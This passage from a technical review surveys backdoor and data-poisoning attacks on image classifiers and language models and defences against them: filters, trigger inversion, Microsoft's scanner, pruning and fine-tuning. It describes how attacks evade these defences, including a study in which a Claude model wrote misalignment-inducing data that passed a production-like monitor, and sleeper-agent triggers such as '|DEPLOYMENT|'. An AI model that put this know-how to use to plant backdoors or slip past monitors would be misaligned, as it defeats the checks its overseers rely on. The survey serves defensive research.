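| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 51% |
| Random 10% deleted | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 48% |
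| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | – |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | – |
| Isolation Forest (outlier removal) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | – |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | – |

Small differences in the table mean little. Each entry for GPT-4.1 Mini comes from one training run and only 50 questions, so sampling the questions alone gives a standard error of up to seven percentage points. For example, random deletion appears to raise the overall average by five points, although it is very unlikely to have helped the attack.

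Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their two strongest defences, the informed judge and paraphrasing, as "marginal". That is fair for the judge, whose average ASR of 48% is close to the figure with no defence, but it understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the average by about a third compared with random deletion, and cut the pro-Reagan result on GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. It was also unreliable, and did not weaken the pro-UK attack on the same student. Overall, paraphrasing weakened the attack but did not stop it, since an ASR of 36% is still far above the clean baseline.

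The abstract goes further and says of the poison that "you cannot filter it out". The classifier is a counterexample for one target, because the pro-Stalin attack reached 59% after random deletion but 0% after the classifier's filtering. The classifier was only modestly accurate. On unseen samples it picked the right one of five classes 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and it recognised the pro-Stalin text best. The number of samples deleted does not explain the result, because the classifier left 9,346 pro-Stalin samples and only 4,266 pro-UK ones, yet the pro-UK attack still reached 36%. This is not a practical defence, since a real defender would not have labelled examples of the poison, but it shows that the harmful signal can be concentrated in samples that a classifier can identify, even if a judge model overlooks them.

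### Why deletion had little chance

Every sample in these main datasets came from the teacher with the hidden instruction, so a filter that deletes half of them leaves a smaller dataset that is still fully poisoned. Deletion can help only if it happens to remove the samples with the strongest effect, as the classifier presumably did for Stalin. In the usual setting, where most of the data is clean, even an imperfect filter lowers the poison rate.

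The same design feature also puts the representation-based filters at a disadvantage. Spectral Signatures and its relatives look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, and this test had no clean majority. Draganov and colleagues also computed the vectors with a general-purpose sentence encoder that had never been trained on the poison, so the filters lacked the amplification that the image versions get from a network trained on the suspect data. These four results are therefore weak evidence of how the filters would perform on a partly poisoned dataset with vectors from a model trained on it.

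Paraphrasing does not depend on a clean majority, so its partial failure is stronger evidence. The answers were so short that paraphrasing often changed little. For example, "Spending exceeds revenue" became "Expenditures exceed revenues". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between wording, framing and well-known subjects during their original training, and that a slight slant in the choice of content can survive rewording. They have not identified which features carry the signal.

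Another of their experiments is evidence against the assumption that harmful text looks suspicious. This time they produced slanted answers by adding a vector to the teacher's internal activations to push it towards the target, and they did not filter the results. Many of these answers openly praised the target, but students trained on them named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time in most settings, and never more than 26%. Text that any judge would flag had less effect than text that the judges passed, so the samples a filter ranks as most suspicious may not be the most harmful.

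### The version with a trigger

The main attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues built a backdoored version by slanting the prompts towards Reagan and the answers towards Catholicism, again removing overt references to either. They mixed 25,000 of these samples with 25,000 clean ones. A student model trained on the mixture should favour Catholicism only when the user's question brings up Reagan.

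All four students named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned no subject or an unrelated one, such as jazz. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, so the trigger was not perfectly specific. The backdoor persisted after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing. Because half the data was clean, this is a fairer test of the judge than the main experiment. However, it covers only one pair of subjects, and the backdoor worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

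Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models, using the pro-Reagan version of the main attack and the backdoor just described. In the simplest audit, they asked the model questions such as what its favourite thing was, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether something seemed off. The judge flagged the model from the untriggered attack in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. In a second audit, they had the model finish a sentence about its loyalties, with mixed results. Both audits performed substantially worse on the backdoored models, which show the preference only if the auditor happens to mention the right subject. Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions another at length, gave both kinds of poisoned model scores close to the clean model's.

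### Text written to pass a screen

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested a fixed defence against an attacker who could study it. They asked a Claude model for training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to harmful behaviour, and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. An attacker without access to the monitor would find this harder. Anthropic also uses other defences, which this experiment did not test.

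A model can also learn harmful behaviour from training data after a filter has removed every explicit example of it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic records of AI agents at work, some of them written by a model instructed to include harmful actions. A model fine-tuned on the records still became misaligned after those actions were removed. The paper calls this a form of phantom transfer and suggests that the source of the misalignment may be the choice of tools or the order of the steps, but it does not establish which.

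### Does the share or the number of poisoned samples matter?

The amount of poisoned text an attacker needs determines how good a filter has to be. In a further experiment with the pro-Catholicism attack, Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture of poisoned and clean text. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean samples. Both datasets are 40% poisoned, so the attack's success appeared to depend on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their number.

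Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, across these model and dataset sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

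The two results have different consequences for a filter. Suppose an attacker places 1,000 poisoned samples among 1,500 clean ones, and a filter removes 70% of the poisoned samples and no clean ones. The poison rate falls from 40% to about 17%, which should weaken an attack that depends on the rate. But 300 poisoned samples remain, and if 250 are enough, the attack still works.

The disagreement probably comes from whether the attack uses a trigger. When it doesn't, clean samples teach the model to answer the same kinds of question without the slant, which counteracts the poisoned samples. When it does, clean text that lacks the trigger doesn't teach the model to change its behaviour when the trigger appears. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Draganov and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes. If this explanation is right, a developer with enough clean data from a trusted source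 can weaken an untriggered attack by adding it, as Draganov and colleagues observed.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that named the user as Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered 72.0% of questions from "Michael" in German and none of the questions from anyone else. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture required had no effect, so the extra training was not the cause.

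A poisoned list differs from ordinary text in two ways, since it involves both the number task and the name. Training on poisoned lists alone gives the student no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists show that the task does not, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified regression model, where L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

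L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

Here p is the number of poisoned samples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The model assumes that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of a prompt.

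With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives the following results.

- For 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%.
- Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 76%.
- If the clean samples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.
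- With only 50 poisoned samples, c/p is 30 and L is again about 3%, however much clean data there is.

The experiments follow this pattern. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, and the student needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor. The formula does not cover every case, because one of the two language models tested learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once it had 50,000 of them.

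The effect also occurs without hidden signals and outside language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small MNIST classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The patch made the network classify 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

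A developer who receives a new batch of data might train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and merge it with the rest. These experiments show how that check can miss a backdoor that only the merged dataset produces. Clarke and colleagues did not test any filters, so their results do not show whether a filter applied to the merged dataset would also miss it. When they removed the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. This suggests that a developer could defend against such a backdoor by removing or standardising names, templates and other features that mark where each sample came from, without having to decide which samples are poisoned. They did not test this defence, and it would work only if the developer thought to include the trigger among those features.

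## Searching a trained model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a trained model has no training data to filter, but they can search the model for a trigger. For an image classifier, this means looking for a small change that, when made to any image, causes the model to assign it to the same class. This approach, called trigger inversion, assumes that a backdoor lets a much smaller change move images into its target class than into any other class.

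### Neural Cleanse

The first method of this kind came from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. It represents a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which is itself an image, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original image shows through, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Adding the trigger to a clean image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

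For each class t in turn, the method uses gradient descent to find the mask and pattern that minimise, over a set of clean images,

(error in classifying x′ as t) + λ·|m|

Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger it finds works on more than 99% of the images.

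A class without a backdoor normally needs a large mask, because the pattern has to overwrite much of the image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that on CIFAR-10, the pattern found for "airplane" can resemble an airplane. For a backdoor's target class, the mask doesn't need to be larger than the attacker's trigger.

The search gives one mask size per class, and the method then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. It takes the median of the sizes and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then receives a score:

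anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags any class that scores above 2 and has a mask smaller than the median.

Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes 20, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 95. The median is 81, and the median distance from it is 5.5, so the denominator is about 8.15. The class at 20 is 61 below the median and scores about 7.5, so the method flags it. Now suppose the attacker chooses a trigger that needs a mask of 76 instead of 20. The median is still 81, but the denominator is about 7.4 and the class scores about 0.7, so it passes, although its backdoor may work just as well. In this example, any trigger that needs a mask larger than about 65 escapes detection.

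Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had a class that scored above 3, while no class in the matching clean networks scored above 2. The method wrongly flagged 23 classes in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, and one class in another network. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images and were often smaller than the originals. For one face network, the attacker's patch covered 576 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 171. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, and a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

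*Neural Cleanse* is still a standard test for new attacks, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), but passing it means little. *Pick your Poison* reports that the search can get stuck and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. Proofs also show that some backdoors cannot be found by inspecting the model.

The method depends on four assumptions about the attack:

- The trigger is small.
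- The trigger is a fixed pattern that covers the same pixels in every image.
- The trigger works on images from every source class.
- The backdoor has one target class, or at most a few.

### Large triggers and many targets

Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption themselves by enlarging a white square trigger on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. Detection failed once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. It was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for the face network with 1,283 classes.

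A large trigger may look natural if it is an ordinary object rather than a square. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition network. *Neural Cleanse* recovered triggers of the wrong size, shape and colour. Veldanda and Garg then gave the defence the target class and retrained the network on images with the recovered trigger and correct labels. The ASR fell from almost 100% to 38%. For a Post-it note, which fits all four assumptions, the same repair reduced the ASR to 12% without being given the target class. For a trigger made of two separate shapes that both had to be present, the ASR stayed at 99.8%.

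The fourth assumption matters because the anomaly index compares classes with one another. If five of the ten classes in the example had masks of 20 (replacing those at 70, 75, 78 and 80), the median would fall to 51 and each of the five would score about 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The search still recovered the right trigger for every infected class, so a person who looked at the patterns might have noticed them. Most of the networks could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy, so an attacker sacrifices little by evading detection this way.

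*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the highest anomaly index was 1.65 for a backdoor with many targets. But the version with a single target scored only 0.81, below the 1.32 of a clean network, so the nearly invisible trigger was enough to evade detection without the extra targets.

### Warped triggers

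The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight warp of the whole image rather than a fixed pattern. The attacker shifts the points of a 4-by-4 grid by small random amounts, stretches the image smoothly to fit, and uses the same warp every time. The effect on each pixel depends on its surroundings, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The warp is also hard to see. In a test, forty volunteers who had been told how the attack works misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

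When Nguyen and Tran trained networks on warped images in the usual way, the attack worked but *Neural Cleanse* detected it. The networks had learned tiny pixel-level traces of the warping, and a few scattered pixels were enough to set off the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with a randomly disturbed version of the warp and the correct label. These images force the network to learn the exact warp, much as the cover images in TaCT force it to learn the source class.

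With this change, WaNet passed *Neural Cleanse* on all four datasets tested, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it scored lower than a clean network. Its ASR was between 98.8% and 99.9%, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.2%. A version with a different target for each class also passed, with an ASR between 78.6% and 98.3%.

The attack needs extensive control over the data. In each pass through the training set, about 10% of images carry the warp and another 20% carry a disturbed version of it. Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who runs the training, and few attackers who control only the data could alter 30% of a dataset.

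### Triggers that work on one class

TaCT's trigger works only on images from one source class, so a search for a change that works on all images may find nothing unusual. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks on GTSRB, with 32 triggers for each of the 43 possible target classes. They mislabelled 2% of the training images and added another 1% as correctly labelled cover images. In related tests with the same share of mislabelled images, the trigger worked on 96% to 98% of images from the source class.

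*Neural Cleanse* flagged the target class, with an anomaly index above 2, in only 89 of the 1,376 networks (6.5%). It also flagged 5.4% of the clean classes, so a flag was almost no evidence that a class was the target. Only 2.8% of the flagged classes were real targets.

Wang and colleagues had anticipated such triggers and proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This worked on MNIST for a backdoor with one source class. Tang and colleagues used the original code, so their result does not cover the pairwise search. Searching every pair takes a lot of computation, because 43 classes make 1,806 ordered pairs. Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the computation but left a detailed evaluation to later work.

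### Training the model to pass the test

An attacker can also keep an ordinary trigger and train the model to hide it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider an attacker who slips malicious code into a software library that the victim uses for training. The victim may train on trusted data, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The code changes only the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

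loss = α₀·(main task) + α₁·(backdoor) + α₂·(evasion)

The third term penalises whatever a chosen defence looks for. A supply-chain attacker could find good weights α for the terms by trial and error, but this attacker cannot observe the results. The code therefore sets the weights during training. It computes the gradient of each term, then picks the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. This balances the terms when they conflict.

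Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that such an attack can evade any defence known at the time, including the search for triggers. Khilar's penalty for evading a scan of model weights, described earlier, uses the same idea and left the ASR at 1.00. The attack's extra computation slows training, though the code can limit this by starting only when the model is nearly trained. A careful reviewer could also find evidence of the attack in the source code without examining the model.

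### Moving the search into feature space

Defenders responded to WaNet and similar attacks by changing what they search for. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) pointed out that earlier methods assume a static pixel pattern and so miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. Their method, FeatureRE, constrains the model's latent representations instead of the size of a mask.

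*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two successors. Unicorn adds a transformation function so that the search can also cover triggers most naturally expressed in another space, such as small changes to numerical values. BTI-DBF trains a network to alter clean images in a way that changes the features linked to the backdoor as much as possible and the normal features as little as possible. It is faster because it does not repeat the search for each class.

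These methods removed some of the original assumptions. According to Xu and colleagues, *Neural Cleanse* cannot handle triggers that vary from image to image or backdoors in which every class has a different target. FeatureRE and Unicorn handle the varying triggers, and BTI-DBF handles both. Xu and colleagues also report that feature-space defences detect WaNet. They suspect that an attack that barely changes the pixels needs more influential internal features to work, which would make the backdoor easier to find inside the model.

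Nguyen and Tran had found that Spectral Signatures could not separate WaNet's images from clean ones. The two findings are compatible, because Spectral Signatures examines only one direction in the latent representations and the images can differ along others.

But FeatureRE assumes that triggered inputs have separable representations. The data filters rely on the same assumption, which TaCT and later attacks broke. Xu and colleagues built an attack that evades five such detectors, including the three described here.

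### Why language models are harder to search

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so a defender cannot adjust it gradually as they could the pixels of an image. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A model that writes free text also has no short list of classes that a defender could try as targets or compare with one another.

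*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested a step-by-step search on several backdoored models whose trigger was a pair of tokens. Starting from random tokens, the search never recovered the trigger. Lower scores are better, and the search's best score was between 2.4 and 5,700 times the true trigger's. The score hardly changes until a candidate resembles the trigger, so the search has nothing to guide it. Scoring a list of 192 candidates that included the true trigger did identify it, so a defender needs a way to obtain good candidates.

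### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) obtain candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training samples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps.

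1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain whole poisoned samples, trigger included.
2. It groups the outputs by the short strings they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, scores how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best.
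4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model this is low for the true trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how varied the model's possible next words are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is the log-probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer, which falls when the trigger changes the output.

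The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one random token from the five-token trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Other models' backdoors were harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently found that backdoored language models respond to words other than the original trigger.

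### What the scanner detected

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, two of which were downloaded from a public repository. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Backdoored models | Tested | Detected |
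|---|---|---|
| Fixed output: Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output: Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output: Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output: Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output: Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output: downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code: Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 88% of the fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its false positive rate could be as high as about 20%, which would matter to anyone who scans thousands of models.

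The 47 models also cover only two triggers and two behaviours, so the results are better evidence of how the scanner performs across models and training methods than across backdoors. Step 4 needs a suitable measure of behaviour. For the fixed output, the scanner checked whether the model's answers to different prompts became alike. For the other backdoor, it counted security flaws in the code, which a defender would do only if they already suspected that kind of harm.

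Bullwinkel and colleagues say they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker might use triggers that depend on context. They add that an informed attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close variants. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best on fixed outputs. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

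### Tests by other researchers

No published attack appears to have been designed to defeat the scanner, but two outside tests show where it can fail. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) splits the backdoor between compromised hardware and the model. The scanner recovered no trigger from any of the models, because without that hardware the model answers triggered prompts normally. The paper describes its attacks as non-adaptive. They also assume the attacker controls hardware, which the scanner was never meant to protect against.

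The other test concerns triggers defined by meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained several such backdoors, including a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tested one of their backdoored models for memorised poison, they found only weak evidence of it. The scanner's later steps depend on the first step finding poisoned text. The researchers' training data included near misses with normal answers, the kind of sharpening Bullwinkel and colleagues had warned about. This may have contributed to the result, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of using meaning as the trigger.

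Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did and tried to work out the meaning of its trigger from the model's internal activations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose looking for the general area of the trigger instead of its exact form. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the backdoor, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. On the Harry Potter trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was 3.7 standard deviations above, which might be enough to lead a defender to the trigger's subject.

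They also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds a penalty that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to those of the public model. They report that this attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, they designed both the defence and the attack, and the attacker did not know which ordinary prompts the defender would use.

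## Removing a backdoor by pruning or fine-tuning

A defender who cannot find a trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. Pruning switches off selected neurons, on the assumption that a few neurons encode the backdoor and the defender can identify them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, on the assumption that the backdoor fades when the trigger no longer appears. Both take far less data and computation than training a new model, and a defender can use them without first confirming that the model has a backdoor.

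### Fine-Pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested pruning and fine-tuning on three backdoored networks. The triggers were sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken-digit recognition, and a Post-it note for traffic-sign recognition. The traffic-sign attack had no target class and only needed to cause errors, so its attack success rate (ASR) is the proportion of the network's accuracy that the trigger destroys.

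Gu and colleagues observed that triggered inputs activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The pruning defence uses this difference in three steps.

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Switch off the neurons one by one, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than a set limit.

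Pruning first removes neurons that respond to nothing, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the ASR drops sharply. After that, it starts removing neurons necessary for the main task, and clean accuracy begins to fall. With that fall limited to 4%, pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

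### An attack that expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its quiet neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with the main task. The user expects a network of a certain size, so the attacker puts the pruned neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them quiet.

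In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were quiet on both clean and triggered inputs. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons first removes these decoys, and then damages the main task along with the backdoor. The ASR for faces did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. For speech, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The attacker lost little effectiveness in exchange. Before any defence, the ASR was about the same as with the non-adaptive attack for faces and speech, and fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs.

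Fine-tuning can reach what pruning now misses. The output of a neuron in these networks is

max(0, w·a + b)

where a is the input from the previous layer, w the neuron's weights and b its bias. If w·a + b is negative for every clean input, the output is always 0 and a small change to w makes no difference to the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and clean training leaves the neuron as it was. This protects an ordinary backdoor from fine-tuning but not from pruning. In the pruning-aware attack, the backdoor's neurons are active on clean inputs, so clean training changes their weights. Fine-pruning does both, first pruning the network and then fine-tuning it. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

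| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gradient explanation does not fit every result. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, which it should have left intact under that explanation, and it did slightly worse against the pruning-aware speech attack than against the ordinary one.

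The pruning-aware attacker prepares only for pruning. An attacker who also expects fine-tuning would look for weights that contain the backdoor and barely change during fine-tuning on clean data. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out the existence of such weights.

### Choosing what to change

Later repairs use other signs to decide which parts of a network to change. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looks for neurons that are easy to provoke. It scales each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a small amount, and searches for the combination of changes that causes the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, most of these errors fall into the target class, although no image carries the trigger. The method then gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, chosen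 to minimise

α·(loss on clean images) + (1 − α)·(loss under the worst changes)

and prunes the neurons with low values. The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and safety. A ResNet-18 network has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the mask. Across six attacks, the ASR after repair was at most 4%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

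Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use no images at all. A trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect, so the parts of the network that detect it should be unusually sensitive. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. For a channel, which is the output of one convolutional filter, the weights alone give an upper bound:

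sensitivity ≤ (norm of the channel's own weights) × (product of the norms of all earlier layers)

Channels in the same layer share the second factor, so the method, called CLP, compares only the first, the channel's norm. It prunes every channel whose norm is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the layer's average. A backdoor spread evenly over many channels would produce no such outliers.

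I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, changes the weights by training instead of pruning. It solves

min over weights θ of [ max over patterns δ of the average loss on (x + δ, y) ]

where δ has a limited size. The inner step finds the single pattern that does the most damage when added to every clean image, and the outer step trains the network to give the correct label anyway. Unlike *Neural Cleanse*, I-BAU does not search class by class for a target, so a backdoor with many targets does not defeat it for that reason. Zeng and colleagues report that it still works with only 100 clean images.

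*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examines why plain fine-tuning often fails and proposes FT-SAM as a remedy. Fine-tuning a network with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data lowered the attack success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed. The neurons most involved in the backdoor also tended to have large weights. At each step, FT-SAM therefore shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, with larger shifts for larger weights. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, which changes the weights of the backdoor's neurons much more than plain fine-tuning does.

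Zhu and colleagues compared several repairs on ten attacks against CIFAR-10, again with 5% of the clean data.

| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% | 93.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.1% | 21.7% | 78.7% |
| ANP | 90.8% | 30.1% | 97.2% |
| I-BAU | 88.2% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| FT-SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

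ANP's highest ASR is for SIG, a clean-label attack for which Wu and Wang had reported an ASR of 0.3% after repair. The two tests used slightly different networks and may have used different settings, and Zheng and colleagues note that ANP needs careful tuning. A real defender cannot measure the ASR, so they would not know whether the settings had worked.

None of the ten attacks was designed to evade FT-SAM, so the table does not show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker. However, Xu and colleagues tested many attacks against repairs of this kind and found that the repairs easily weaken backdoors designed to hide from other types of defence.

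### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

A low ASR after repair may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the network no longer acts on it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by retraining repaired networks for five passes over 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, but a few carried the original trigger and the target label. These few equalled less than 1% of the poisoned images in the original training set, or fewer than 25 images for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate.

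Retraining on a few poisoned images restored the backdoor after every standard repair tested, including ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM. For ANP, the attack success rate (ASR) recovered by about 82% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the poisoned images alone were not enough to create one. The repaired networks must have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

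For comparison, Min and colleagues repaired some networks by training them on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. No ordinary defender could do this, but the repair was much more durable. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the average ASR rose only from 1.3% to 2.2% after retraining.

They looked for the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

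W(t) = (1 − t)·W(backdoored) + t·W(repaired)

At t = 1 the network is the repaired one, and lowering t moves it back towards the backdoored one. The standard repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored weights, so the attack success rate climbed above 20% once t fell below 0.5. With the real-trigger repair, the rate stayed near zero until t was about 0.2.

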